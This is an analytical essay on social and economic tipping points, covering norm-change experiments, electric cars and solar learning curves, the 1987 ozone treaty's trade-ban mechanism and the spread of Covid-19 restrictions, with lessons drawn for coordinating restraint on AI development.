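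In the groups with political pictures, the change did not spread on average. Every Republican group had settled on Trump and every Democratic group on Biden. After the payments changed, some members switched and others refused, so the groups kept mismatching and losing money. People with stronger party feelings were less likely to switch, but only in the groups with political pictures, which suggests that loyalty was the main obstacle. The result was similar after the news networks called the election.

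Ehret and colleagues described the link between choice and identity as trivial. It was trivial as far as the payments went, but choosing a picture of the other party's candidate in triumph during those weeks can't have felt trivial to a committed supporter. The experiment shows that a party label can stop a cascade even when material interests don't differ, though weaker labels might not do the same. Supporters of restraint on AI still have a reason to avoid having one party adopt the cause as its own.

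### Judging whether a custom could tip

Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), a survey of research on changing norms in developing countries, divides the reasons for any action into the value people place on it, its material payoff and the influence of other people. Tipping requires the influence of other people to outweigh the other two for most of the population. According to the experiments, the first people to change also need a way to bear their losses, everyone needs a reason to expect change at the same time, and the old behaviour must not be a sign of loyalty.

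Observers can check some of this before a campaign begins. Where people who follow a custom live among people who don't, as in Gezira, social influence has already had the chance to unite them and has failed. Where everyone follows it, they may be trapped, each waiting for the others to stop, or they may all want the custom. These two situations look the same from outside, which also makes it hard to interpret a group of AI developers that all keep building more powerful systems.

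A custom can still change when people's thresholds vary widely, but the change may be gradual. Krueger and colleagues compare Granovetter's model to a bundle of fibres under an increasing load. The bundle breaks suddenly if all the fibres are equally strong, but a few fibres at a time if their strengths vary widely. Campaigners against a custom of this kind have to keep persuading people for progress to continue.

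Campaigners can also try to make conditions more favourable to change. Some programmes offer families an alternative ceremony that marks a girl's coming of age without cutting. There is little evidence yet on whether this reduces cutting, though a field experiment in Malawi found that offering substitutes for existing customs reduced early marriage and teenage pregnancy. Efferson, Vogt and von Flüe, in *Activating cultural evolution for good when people differ from each other*, suggest using entertaining stories with an educational message, partly because nobody yet knows how to choose the right people to persuade first.

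A substitute may preserve part of the harm, however. Around 1969, a village on the Nile in northern Sudan switched from infibulation, the most severe form of genital cutting, to a less severe form, so its girls were still cut. The marriage market changed so fast that some infibulated women remained single while their younger sisters and cousins, who had the newer procedure, married. Mackie later cited the case as evidence that infibulation was a coordination norm.

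## Electric cars, solar power and the climate argument for deliberate tipping

Like the families in that Nile village, people who buy cars and electricity have an alternative. If it gets cheaper every year, they may eventually switch without anyone persuading them. Climate researchers have based much of their argument for deliberate tipping on this kind of change, and they have gone further than anyone else in turning the theory into a plan.

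### What the experts proposed

*Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth's climate by 2050* (Otto, Donges and colleagues, 2020) starts from the premise that, to stop adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere by 2050, the world would eventually have to cut emissions by 7 percent a year or more. That is far faster than they fell during the Second World War or the collapse of communism, and ordinary policy was far from achieving this. The researchers therefore looked for small interventions with large effects.

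The researchers sent a survey to more than 1,000 specialists in climate and sustainability. The 133 who completed it suggested 207 candidates. The researchers then invited 17 experts to a workshop to choose the most promising ones, and searched the literature for evidence on each. They ended up with interventions in six areas.

| Area | Proposed intervention | Estimated time to trigger tipping |
|---|---|---|
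| Energy | Move subsidies from fossil fuels to clean energy | 10 to 20 years |
| Energy | Let towns and households generate their own power | Less than 10 years |
| Cities | Build carbon-neutral cities | About 10 years |
| Finance | Sell off investments in fossil fuels | Possibly hours |
| Values | Convince people that burning fossil fuels is immoral | 30 to 40 years |
| Education | Teach about climate change at all levels | 10 to 20 years |
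| Information | Disclose the emissions behind products | A few years |

The time estimates are rough, and some conflict with the paper's own criteria. Otto and colleagues set out to consider only interventions that could trigger tipping within about 15 years, and the moral campaign clearly fails that test. The estimate of hours for finance reflects how fast stock markets can move, but a crash in oil shares would not by itself close any oil wells.

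Most of the experts gave no figure for their tipping points. The paper gives a general range of 17 to 20 percent of a market or population, but its source is a business book, *The 80/20 Principle*. For energy, however, the experts named a measurable threshold, the point at which clean energy becomes cheaper than fossil energy. They were also more confident about energy than about values. Asked how sure they were that tipping would happen and contribute substantially by 2050, they gave energy an average of 3.8 on a six-point scale and values a 3, which meant "rather uncertain".

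Otto and colleagues warned that their sample was small and unrepresentative, with too many academics and too few people from poorer countries. The survey is a good record of what some specialists thought worth trying, but weak evidence that any of it would work.

### Who moves first

Smith, Christie and Willis, in *Letter in response to Otto et al (2020)*, pointed out that all of these interventions require radical action by a national or local government, which makes them odd "starting points" for a transformation. In their view, governments act late. A broad coalition of people and organizations must mobilize around a cause and reach a critical mass before politicians feel bold enough to assemble their own coalitions and legislate.

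The letter also objected to the comparison with infectious disease. A person can catch flu from one contact, but most people need to see several others take a demanding or unfamiliar step before they take it themselves. Sociologists call this complex contagion, and it spreads best through local clusters of close ties. A campaign that reaches many strangers once may therefore achieve less than one that builds a few tight-knit groups.

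In their *Reply to Smith et al* (2020), Otto, Donges and two co-authors accepted most of this but maintained that investors, homeowners, managers and teachers could also begin a change. They also noted that in most European countries, more than 90 percent of people surveyed thought the climate was changing and that human activity was a cause, and more than 70 percent expected the effects to be bad. Yet after 30 years of international climate action, national governments had been "largely ineffective". Otto and her co-authors blamed lobbying, misinformation and politicians' focus on the next election, but left open when a movement's support turns into law.

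That is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects public worry about AI to produce limits by itself, because near-universal agreement about the problem was not enough in those countries.

### How a falling price feeds on itself

Tim Lenton, a climate scientist at the University of Exeter, is the best-known advocate of deliberate tipping. He and many colleagues have set out the argument in the Global Tipping Points reports.

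Global Tipping Points' *Positive tipping points in technology, economy and society* (2023) stressed that beneficial tipping points "don't just happen", because governments and investors first have to create the right conditions. The report favoured small coalitions over large ones. For example, if China, the European Union and the United States all announced future bans on selling petrol cars, they could bring forward a worldwide tipping point for electric cars.

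Two years later, Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues (2025), in *Positive Tipping Points*, added a test for deciding where to attempt tipping. Planners first check whether the system, or a similar one, has tipped before. If not, they check whether it contains any feedback that could become strong enough to drive a change. If neither is true, tipping is unlikely and planners should expect change to happen some other way. The best candidates in their assessment are small, standardized products that factories can make in huge numbers, such as solar panels and batteries. Nuclear power stations, carbon capture plants and building renovations are poor candidates because each project is complicated and partly custom-made.

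For a product like an electric car, the feedback works as follows.

1. A subsidy, tax break or sales requirement gives manufacturers their first sizeable market.
2. They build larger factories. This spreads fixed costs over more cars, and engineers and workers learn to make each one with less material and labour.
3. The cost per car falls, and competition passes at least some of the saving on to buyers.
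4. The lower price attracts people who would not have paid the old one.
5. The larger market makes it worthwhile to build charging stations and set up suppliers, so the car becomes more convenient to own. The new industry also lobbies for policies that protect it.
6. Sales rise again, and the process returns to step 2.

The usual formula for steps 2 and 3 goes back to a 1936 article on the cost of aeroplanes by the engineer T. P. Wright. If the unit cost was C₁ when total production to date was Q₁, then at total production Q it is:

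C(Q) = C₁ × (Q/Q₁)^(−b)

The number b measures how fast the industry learns. If each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20 percent, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, and b is about 0.32. This is roughly the rate for solar modules since the 1970s, according to Otto and colleagues. A product that costs $100 when manufacturers have made a million units would then develop like this:

| Total units made | Cost per unit |
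|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 |
| 2 million | $80 |
| 4 million | $64 |
| 8 million | $51 |
| 16 million | $41 |
| 32 million | $33 |

Suppose the polluting rival costs $50. The new product reaches cost parity after about 8.6 million units. Until then, somebody has to cover the difference on every unit sold, a total of about $107 million, but after that the support can stop. If costs fell half as fast, by 10 percent per doubling, parity would take about 96 million units and about $790 million in support. This is why advocates care so much about picking products with steep learning curves.

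A curve fitted to past prices does not prove that increased production lowered them, since lower prices also increase sales. For solar panels, Otto and colleagues cite research concluding that policies that enlarged the market played a key role in lowering prices.

The feedback must also be strong enough. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, express this as the loop gain g:

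change in the next round = g × change in this round

If g is below 1, each round of growth is smaller than the last and the process fades, but if g is above 1, the process sustains itself. In the example, making 10 percent more units lowers the cost by about 3 percent, so g reaches 1 only if a 3 percent price cut raises sales by 10 percent. Such a small cut is unlikely to raise sales that much while the new product costs twice as much as the old one, but when the two prices are close, it can persuade many people to switch at once. The loop is therefore most likely to become self-sustaining around cost parity, and governments usually have to pay to get the product there.

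### Norway, China and the United States

Alkemade and colleagues date the tipping point of the Norwegian car market to around 2012, when battery-powered cars made up about 3 percent of new cars sold. The share was about 17 percent in 2015, passed half in 2020 and reached 89 percent in 2024. The 2012 share was far below the 25 percent threshold in the naming experiment, which suggests that price and convenience mattered more than the number of neighbours who had already switched.

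The Norwegian government taxed petrol cars heavily, exempted electric ones from purchase tax and value-added tax, and let electric-car drivers use special lanes. Many buyers therefore faced similar prices for the two kinds of car long before electric cars cost as little to make. Norway also had unusual advantages, since it has no carmakers to protect and generates almost all its electricity from hydropower. In 2023 the government began charging value-added tax on part of the price of expensive electric cars, and electric cars' share of sales kept rising. But it kept the taxes on petrol cars, so nobody yet knows what Norwegians would buy if the government stopped favouring electric cars.

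China is a better test. Its government subsidized purchases for more than a decade, required carmakers to produce a quota of electric cars or buy credits from others, and made number plates for electric cars much easier to get in several large cities. Fully electric cars and plug-in hybrids rose from about 6 percent of sales in 2020 to more than a quarter in 2022. The national purchase subsidy ended that December, but their share still climbed to nearly half in 2024. By then, about two thirds of the fully electric cars on sale cost less than comparable petrol cars, even without incentives. Some support remained, including a tax exemption, but the continued growth is what one would expect of a market that had reached cost parity.

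In the United States, by contrast, electric car sales fell after a subsidy ended. *Introduction* (Smith, Powell and colleagues, 2023), the opening chapter of the first report's part on positive tipping points, had listed the country among the markets "fast approaching" a tipping point for electric cars. Congress then ended the federal tax credit of up to $7,500 per car for purchases after 30 September 2025. Buyers hurried to beat the deadline, and sales reached a record of about 440,000 in the third quarter. In the fourth quarter, sales fell to about 235,000, more than a third below the same quarter a year earlier.

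The rush makes the fall look larger than it was, because many September buyers would otherwise have bought later. Over the two quarters combined, sales were about 6 percent lower than in the second half of 2024. They stalled rather than collapsed, but worldwide sales grew by about a fifth that year.

The American market did not show the hysteresis expected of one that has tipped. Abrams and colleagues explain that one country can tip at a level of sales where another does not because the threshold for electric cars depends on at least six things: the price difference, charging stations, battery range, what other drivers do, government incentives and the price of petrol. Strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The United States had cheap petrol, and its 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars kept out the models whose prices had fallen furthest, which weakened the third step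 of the loop for American buyers.

The 2023 report warned that withdrawing public money too early can delay or endanger tipping, so the American stall does not contradict it. But the warning makes the theory hard to refute, because its supporters can say that the market had tipped if sales keep growing after a subsidy ends, and that the government withdrew the subsidy too soon if they don't. To make a useful forecast, forecasters have to specify the threshold beforehand, and cost parity is one of the few they can specify.

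### More clean power, and more fossil fuel too

The figures for solar power are more impressive than those for cars. According to Smith, Powell and colleagues, solar and wind capacity doubles every three and a half years. In 2025, Alkemade and colleagues reported that solar capacity was doubling every three years, although China accounted for 65 percent of the capacity added in 2024. They also expect the shifts to solar power and electric cars to reinforce each other. Cheap batteries let power grids store solar electricity, which makes solar more useful, and cheap solar electricity makes electric cars cheaper to run.

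So far, all this has not restrained fossil fuel use worldwide. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025, because people used more energy and the new panels covered only part of the increase. Solar panels supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy that people and businesses use, so even very fast growth takes time to show up in the total. If electricity demand stayed constant, three more doublings would bring solar to more than half of all electricity, which would take about nine years at the present pace. Growth usually slows before then, as the best sites fill up and grids can't easily absorb so much power at midday.

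In some places fossil fuel use did fall. Alkemade and colleagues link the rise of electric cars in Norway to an accelerating fall in that sector's emissions. Noema's *How Positive Climate Tipping Points Could Save Our Planet* recounts Lenton's favourite case, the British power sector. It got about 40 percent of its electricity from coal and phased coal out almost completely within a decade, and the last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024. Cheaper wind power, which the government supported, helped, and so did a carbon tax that made coal plants more expensive to run than gas plants.

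Such policies need lasting support. The German government used the shift in public opinion after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident to speed up its move to renewable energy. By 2020, Otto and colleagues thought this often-praised effort had faded because society and politicians had not kept supporting it.

### Arguments over the word

As the idea became popular, people applied it to almost anything, which the political scientist Manjana Milkoreit criticized in *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023). Smith, Powell and colleagues cited her when they conceded that the term had suffered "some overuse and misuse". They thought the evidence of tipping points was good for solar power, wind power and electric cars, but less well established for other human systems.

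Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that researchers should use more specific terms. They doubt that one concept is much use for describing ocean currents, social cohesion, clean energy prices and food waste. In their view, changes that look abrupt have often built up over decades through many large and small events, and crediting the last event hides the earlier ones. Solar power supports this view. Its cost has followed much the same curve since the 1970s, and the only sudden change was in which source of power was cheaper.

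Their other main objection is that warnings of climate tipping points don't seem to persuade people to act. Scientists began giving these warnings partly to create a sense of urgency, but Kopp and colleagues found little sign that they lead to action. People respond best to threats that seem certain and close, and a climate tipping point seems neither. In one experiment, participants who read about tipping points and those who read about steady climate change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought the problem was. Kopp and colleagues think concrete disasters are more likely to lead to action, since they can open the way for policies that experts have already prepared. Campaigners for restraint on AI face the same difficulty when they warn that after a certain point AI will be impossible to control.

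The defenders have answered mainly by tightening the definition. Abrams and colleagues, who include both Lenton and Milkoreit, require feedback, a threshold and persistence. They exclude the spread of smartphones, which had strong feedback and was hard to reverse but lacked a sharp threshold. The stricter definition is welcome, but it is not obvious why smartphones fail it and electric cars in Norway pass, since both spread along a fairly smooth S-shaped curve.

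Smith, Folke and colleagues (2026), who again include Lenton, Otto and Milkoreit, concede more in *Criticality and critical agency in societal tipping processes towards sustainability*. They think a single threshold for a society is difficult to find, and that it is potentially very risky to assume that someone who triggers a change can steer it. They would rather study how close a society is to changing and what brings it closer, such as a weakened establishment or a ready alternative. They also distinguish tipping from bans and carbon taxes, which aim to change behaviour by direct control and do not depend on feedback.

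After these concessions, the argument about prices is the strongest part of the original case. The distinction between tipping and direct control also applies to AI. A law against training more powerful models, however quickly it passed, would be a tipping point only if it made it easier for other governments to follow.

### A product with no obvious replacement

Alkemade and colleagues rank going without a product as the best way to reduce harm and switching to a cleaner one as the second best, so walking or cycling ranks above driving an electric car. But nearly all their success stories are about switching. They explain that most research, policy design and money have gone into technology, and that they found the signs of a broader turn away from consumption too weak to discuss.

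Restraint on AI mostly belongs in the first category. A driver who switches to an electric car still gets to work, while a company that holds back from a more powerful AI system loses whatever that system would have done for it. The price of any given level of AI ability also keeps falling. Sales pay for data centres and research, which make the systems better and cheaper and so bring in more customers. The same loop sells electric cars, but here it works against people who want to slow AI down. They cannot subsidize restraint for a few years and then rely on falling costs to spread it.

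Safer or narrower AI might substitute for general systems. A narrow system does one kind of job, such as reading mammograms or predicting the shapes of proteins, and can do little else. If such systems gave people most of what they wanted, fewer would miss the general ones. Judging by the electric car, a substitute has to meet three conditions.

A safer substitute for general AI models has to do what customers need. Narrow systems can do so in parts of medicine and science, where customers know exactly what they need. But general models appeal to customers because a single system can handle thousands of tasks, including ones nobody planned for. Some buyers, such as armed forces or companies that want AI to carry out their research, may want the very abilities that make a system dangerous.

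It also has to become cheap. In the earlier example, 32 million units of one product brought the unit cost down to $33. If 16 unrelated products shared those sales equally, each would reach only 2 million units and cost $80. A general model has a similar advantage over a collection of narrow ones because its developer can spread the cost of training over every use. Narrow systems are often far smaller, which may offset that advantage in some markets.

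The third condition may be the hardest to meet. Investment in battery factories does not improve petrol engines, but narrow and general AI use many of the same chips, data centres and engineers. A boom in narrow systems could therefore make general ones cheaper to build. The world would then get more of both, much as solar power has grown so far while emissions have risen to record levels.

A safer general model avoids some of these problems, since it does the same work as its rivals. Customers will pay for safety that protects them, such as an assistant that doesn't delete their files. They have much less reason to pay for protection against harms that fall mainly on others, such as a model helping a stranger build a weapon or escaping everyone's control. Carbon emissions pose the same problem, and no learning curve solves it. Britain addressed it for coal by adding the harm to the price.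 A government could try the same with AI by making developers liable for the damage their systems cause or requiring them to insure against it, though a developer might avoid such a rule by moving abroad.

A substitute could still make restraint easier to accept, even if it never won the market without help. A developer with a profitable line of narrow or safer systems would lose less under a limit on the most powerful ones, and might resist it less. Something like this happened with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, whose manufacturers had other chemicals to sell.

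## The ozone treaty of 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light, so thinning it causes more skin cancer and cataracts. In 1987 governments signed a treaty to halve their use of CFCs, and by 1996 rich countries had almost stopped making them. The economist Scott Barrett attributes part of this success to a tipping point negotiators built into the treaty.

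### From research to binding cuts

The first ozone agreement, the Vienna Convention of March 1985, set no limits. Its 28 signatories promised to share research and, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* recounts, let the United Nations Environment Programme start negotiations on a stronger agreement. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

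The ozone hole alarmed the public, but nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused it. A few months before the treaty was ready, UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, told negotiators of his earlier concern that scientists appeared divided, according to its record of the session. Aircraft measurements established the cause only after the signing. Governments therefore first limited CFCs based on a plausible theory and a frightening observation, then tightened the limits as the evidence improved.

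| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1987 | 24 countries sign the Montreal Protocol, which freezes CFC use and then halves it by 1999 |
| January 1989 | The treaty takes effect with about 30 members |
| June 1990 | Members agree to end CFC use by 2000 and to pay poorer countries' costs |
| November 1992 | Rich countries bring their deadline forward to 1996 |
| 2009 | Every member of the United Nations has ratified |
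| 2010 | The deadline for developing countries passes |

The United States pushed for deep cuts, while the European Community, whose companies exported CFCs, wanted little more than a cap on production. American companies had a reason to want a treaty because Congress and the courts were pressing the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate CFCs at home, and domestic rules alone would have burdened them but not their European competitors.

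DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had about a quarter of the world market. It had identified a leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, but did not bring it to market while CFCs were cheaper. As late as 1986, a DuPont spokesman saw "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", as quoted in Environmental History's *This Day in History*. The objection was to unilateral rules, and DuPont came out in favour of international limits that same year. In March 1988, after new evidence of ozone loss outside Antarctica, it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

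The prospect of regulation explains the timing of American industry's turn better than DuPont's success in developing alternatives by 1986, which is the explanation the Rapid Transition Alliance gives. DuPont had known of the main alternative for ten years, and the prospect of regulation gave it a reason to expect that customers would pay more for a substitute.

### A treaty with a tipping point

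The negotiators still had to stop countries from staying outside the treaty and letting others protect the ozone layer for them, so they banned trade between members and non-members in CFCs and products containing them. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the ban was the main incentive to join, and that the threat alone was enough. The threat was credible because members would gain by carrying it out. Without the ban, CFC production could have moved to non-members, who would have sold the gases back to everyone else.

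*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) uses a simple model of ten identical states to show how such a ban works.

- A state that keeps using CFCs gains 5 from them.
- A state that gives them up loses that 5, but its cut is worth 2 to every state, including itself. Giving them up therefore costs it 3 overall.
- Free trade with each partner is worth 1.5.

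If trade did not depend on membership, a state would always do better by 3 if it stayed out, so nobody would join. Now suppose members and non-members stop trading with each other. If k other states have joined, the payoffs are:

joining = 2(k + 1) + 1.5k

staying out = 5 + 2k + 1.5(9 − k)

On a graph with k on the horizontal axis, the line for joining starts far below the line for staying out, because a lone member has nobody to trade with. But it rises by 3.5 with each new member, while the line for staying out rises by only 0.5, because outsiders benefit from the new member's protection of the ozone layer but lose a trading partner. The lines cross at k = 5.5.

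| Other states that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 19.5 | 21 |
| 6 | 23 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 33.5 | 23 |

Once six states have joined, each of the other four gains by joining too. The ban has turned the problem into an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back if the others do, but not if it would be alone. In general, with N states, a net cost of giving up CFCs g and a value of trade with each partner b, the tipping point is:

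(N − 1)/2 + g/2b

The tipping point is always more than half of the other states. If g is larger than b(N − 1), the value of trade with everyone else, there is no tipping point and staying out is always better.

Getting six states to join is the hard part, because a state that joined alone would fall from 18.5 to 2. A minimum number of ratifications solves this. If the treaty binds nobody until six states have ratified it, an early ratifier risks nothing. That state carries on as before if too few others follow, and once enough do, the rest have a reason to join.

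Barrett and Dannenberg tested the idea on German students in groups of five. In some groups, any one member could commit the whole group to the linked game, and everyone then chose freely whether to contribute. In others, the linked game began only if the number of members voting for it was enough to pass the tipping point, and those members had to contribute. When trade was worth relatively little, all 20 groups of the first kind tried the linked game, but fewer than half succeeded. Only three quarters of the second kind tried it, but all of those succeeded. Requiring a minimum number of ratifications makes failure less likely once countries commit themselves, but waiting for the last few can delay a treaty indefinitely.

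To take effect, the Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption. The consumption requirement mattered because states differ greatly, and 11 small ones could have ratified without giving any others a reason to follow.

There is some direct evidence that ratifications encouraged one another. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, used ratification dates to estimate how countries influenced each other. In Barrett and Dannenberg's summary, early ratifications caused further ones because of the trade ban. Money also helped. China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' extra costs, and by July 2007 the fund for this purpose had received $2.27 billion, according to Barrett.

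### An unusually easy problem?

Other explanations make the tipping point less important. The rich countries may have wanted to cut CFCs anyway. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. It estimated benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if the country acted alone. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers this balance of costs and benefits central to American support for the treaty, which the Senate approved unanimously. In terms of the threshold model, the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, had a threshold close to zero.

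Sandler and Murdoch went further and suggested that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". They found that national income and two measures of countries' preferences accounted for most of the variation in CFC cuts in the late 1980s, as one would expect if each country had acted in its own interest.

Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, objected that most of Murdoch and Sandler's emissions data were imputed and showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the United Nations. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that they had used the figures policymakers had at the time. Their reply supports using the data to show what governments believed, but not to show that the cuts took place. Either way, early cuts by rich countries do little to explain why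 poorer ones joined later.

The small number of producers also helped. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* points out that the treaty's early members included all the major ones. A government had to deal with a few chemical companies rather than millions of people who drove cars or heated their homes. Those companies were also the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market in place of the one it closed.

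Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, found that the treaty itself increased research and invention in alternatives to CFCs, and disputes the usual account that replacements were already available. Companies had known of promising molecules, but still had to test them for safety, redesign equipment and build factories. If Dugoua is right, the treaty started a second reinforcing feedback, in which the first limits created a market for substitutes, better substitutes made deeper cuts cheaper, and governments could then agree to a complete phase-out.

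Barrett accepts much of the case against his own emphasis, calling the starting conditions "unusually favourable" because ozone loss harmed every country and the gases were fairly cheap to replace. But he thinks the problem looks easy only in hindsight. DeSombre (2000) likewise notes in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that when the talks began, both the harm and the cost of preventing it were uncertain.

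No study has cleanly separated these causes. Probably the benefits to rich countries best explain why the treaty began, and new substitutes best explain why it grew stricter so quickly. The trade ban and the fund matter most in explaining why it spread to countries with less to gain. On this reading, the initial group of willing countries formed for other reasons, and the tipping point then helped the treaty spread worldwide.

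The change has lasted. In 2018, air measurements showed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell back within about two years. The ozone layer is recovering, but the Antarctic hole will probably not close until the 2060s because CFCs stay in the atmosphere so long.

### A third of the world's states

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed a different tipping point for international rules. At first, campaigners have to persuade governments one at a time. Once a critical mass has adopted the rule, other governments follow in a "norm cascade" because they want to be respected members of the international community. Eventually, people take the rule for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a rule.

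One of their main examples is women's right to vote. After the first American women's rights convention in 1848, it took more than 80 years for 20 countries to adopt it, about a third of those that existed in 1930. Another 48 followed in the next 20 years, many without much of a campaign at home.

Finnemore and Sikkink admitted that nobody had a theory of why tipping should happen at that point or a way to predict it. The Montreal Protocol does not fit the figure well. When it took effect in 1989, fewer than a fifth of the world's states had ratified it, but they accounted for roughly four fifths of CFC consumption. Finnemore and Sikkink did allow for some states mattering more than others, and called a state "critical" if the rule could not achieve its purpose without that state.

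Several critical states stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Campaigners formed an international coalition in 1992. By May 1997, about 60 states supported a ban, again roughly a third of all states, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The United States, Russia and China did not. The political scientist Margarita Petrova argues that such rules can spread despite great-power opposition, and even because of it, when campaigners and sympathetic governments work together to stigmatize a weapon.

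The landmine treaty spread faster than the ozone treaty, but the restraint it produced was much less complete. Most countries gave up landmines, but Russia kept its stockpile and used mines on a huge scale after invading Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which had joined the treaty even though Russia had not, announced that they were leaving because of the Russian threat.

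An AI treaty might make developing more powerful systems less respectable even if the leading developers' governments refused to join. But the landmine case suggests that governments care less about respectability when they feel threatened.

### What AI has in common with CFCs

The most useful similarity is that the supply of advanced AI chips is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Countries that control this supply could refuse chips to states outside an agreement. Like the CFC trade ban, this would both punish outsiders and slow the activity that the agreement was meant to limit. The threat would weaken as outsiders learned to make their own chips.

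But a government that expects AI to bring great wealth or military power would give up far more by joining than it did with CFCs. In the ten-state example, trade with all nine others is worth 13.5. If a state lost 14 through restraint instead of 3, it would stay out even if everyone else had joined. A wider trade ban would raise the value of membership, but members would also lose more by enforcing it, which makes the threat less credible.

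AI also has no visible harm that governments agree on. The ozone hole appeared on satellite maps, and people already feared skin cancer. Scientists could check compliance with the treaty by sampling the air, but they can't find out what a data centre is computing that way. DuPont had identified a substitute for CFCs, though a more expensive one, more than ten years before the treaty, while the most powerful AI systems have no obvious substitute.

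Negotiators on AI could still copy the treaty's requirement that the countries ratifying it account for a minimum share of consumption. If an AI agreement took effect only once countries with most of the world's advanced computing power had ratified it, the first to sign would not have to hold back alone. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, found evidence that countries changed their output before the negotiations to obtain more generous limits, and that world production of CFCs rose as a result. Negotiators on AI would have to avoid repeating this mistake, because governments would have a reason to build more data centres first if they expected future limits to depend on how much computing power each country already had.

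## The spread of Covid-19 restrictions in March 2020

It took 22 years for every member of the United Nations to join the ozone treaty. In March 2020, governments accepted much greater disruption within about two weeks, without a treaty. They closed schools, banned gatherings and told people to stay at home to slow the spread of a new coronavirus. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 in Europe in 2020* (Hunter, Colón-González and colleagues, 2021) lists the dates of these measures in 30 European countries.

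| Measure | Countries that had adopted it | Countries that had adopted it by 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on gatherings | 24 by 15 March | 29 |
| School closures | 27 by 16 March | 29 |
| Stay-at-home orders | 17 by 24 March | 19 |

Of the 30 countries, only Italy closed its schools before 10 March, and 26 closed theirs in the following seven days. In the United States, California's governor issued the first statewide stay-at-home order on 19 March, and 42 of the 50 governors had issued one by 7 April (Murray and Murray, *Following the Science?*, 2022). Worldwide, 157 countries closed their schools within eight weeks of the first country to do so. *Diffusion by Leadership* (2025) counts 13 that acted before they had recorded a case.

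### Conditions at home or other countries' example

*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines whether governments were reacting to conditions at home or following similar countries. It uses daily records from 15 January to 30 March 2020 for 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The records cover five nationwide measures: school closures, workplace closures, cancellations of public events, restrictions on movement within the country and public information campaigns.

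For each measure a country had not yet adopted, their model estimates the rate at which it would do so on a given day:

daily rate of adoption = baseline rate × exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …)

Each X is a fact about the country, such as its number of hospital beds. A one-unit rise in X multiplies the rate by the corresponding exp(β), called a hazard ratio. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Change | Hazard ratio | Effect on speed of adoption |
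|---|---|---|
| One more country in the region has adopted the measure | 1.32 | 32% faster |
| One more hospital bed per 1,000 people | 0.70 | 30% slower |
| One more point on a 100-point index of democracy | 0.94 | 6% slower |
| One more Covid death per 100,000 people | 0.10 | Too uncertain to tell |

The effects multiply, so a country with five neighbours that had already acted would adopt a measure about four times as fast as one with none. Strong democracies were slower to act but more influenced by what their neighbours did. In the fitted equation, one more adoption nearby sped up adoption by roughly 20 percent in a country somewhat less democratic than average, and by roughly 50 percent in one somewhat more democratic.

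Sebhatu and colleagues slightly overstated their case when they concluded that the number of earlier adopters nearby was a better predictor of when a country adopted restrictions than the country's own needs were. Densely populated countries acted faster and countries with many hospital beds acted more slowly, as one would expect if governments were considering their own needs. The weak link between deaths and timing is also hard to interpret, because a government that closes schools to prevent deaths has to do so before many people have died.

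### How imitation creates a threshold

In March 2020 nobody knew how well each measure worked or what harm it would do. A government that copied its neighbours could assume they had some reason for acting, and was safer from blame if things went wrong. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis, whom Sebhatu and colleagues quote, wrote that measures in one country put pressure on others "under fear of being accused of negligence".

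A simple model shows how this pressure produces a threshold. Suppose restrictions cost a government c and bring it a benefit a by protecting its own people. If it does nothing, it also suffers blame of d times x, where x is the share of similar countries that have acted. It then acts when a + dx is at least c, so its threshold is:

x = (c − a)/d

Suppose c is 10 and d is 8. A government with a severe outbreak, for which a is 10, has a threshold of zero, so it acts without waiting for others. Italy was in roughly this position in early March. A government for which a is 8 follows once a quarter of its peers have acted, and one for which a is 6 waits for half. So very few governments had to act first, but they needed a deadly epidemic to make them do it.

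### The same news, or each other?

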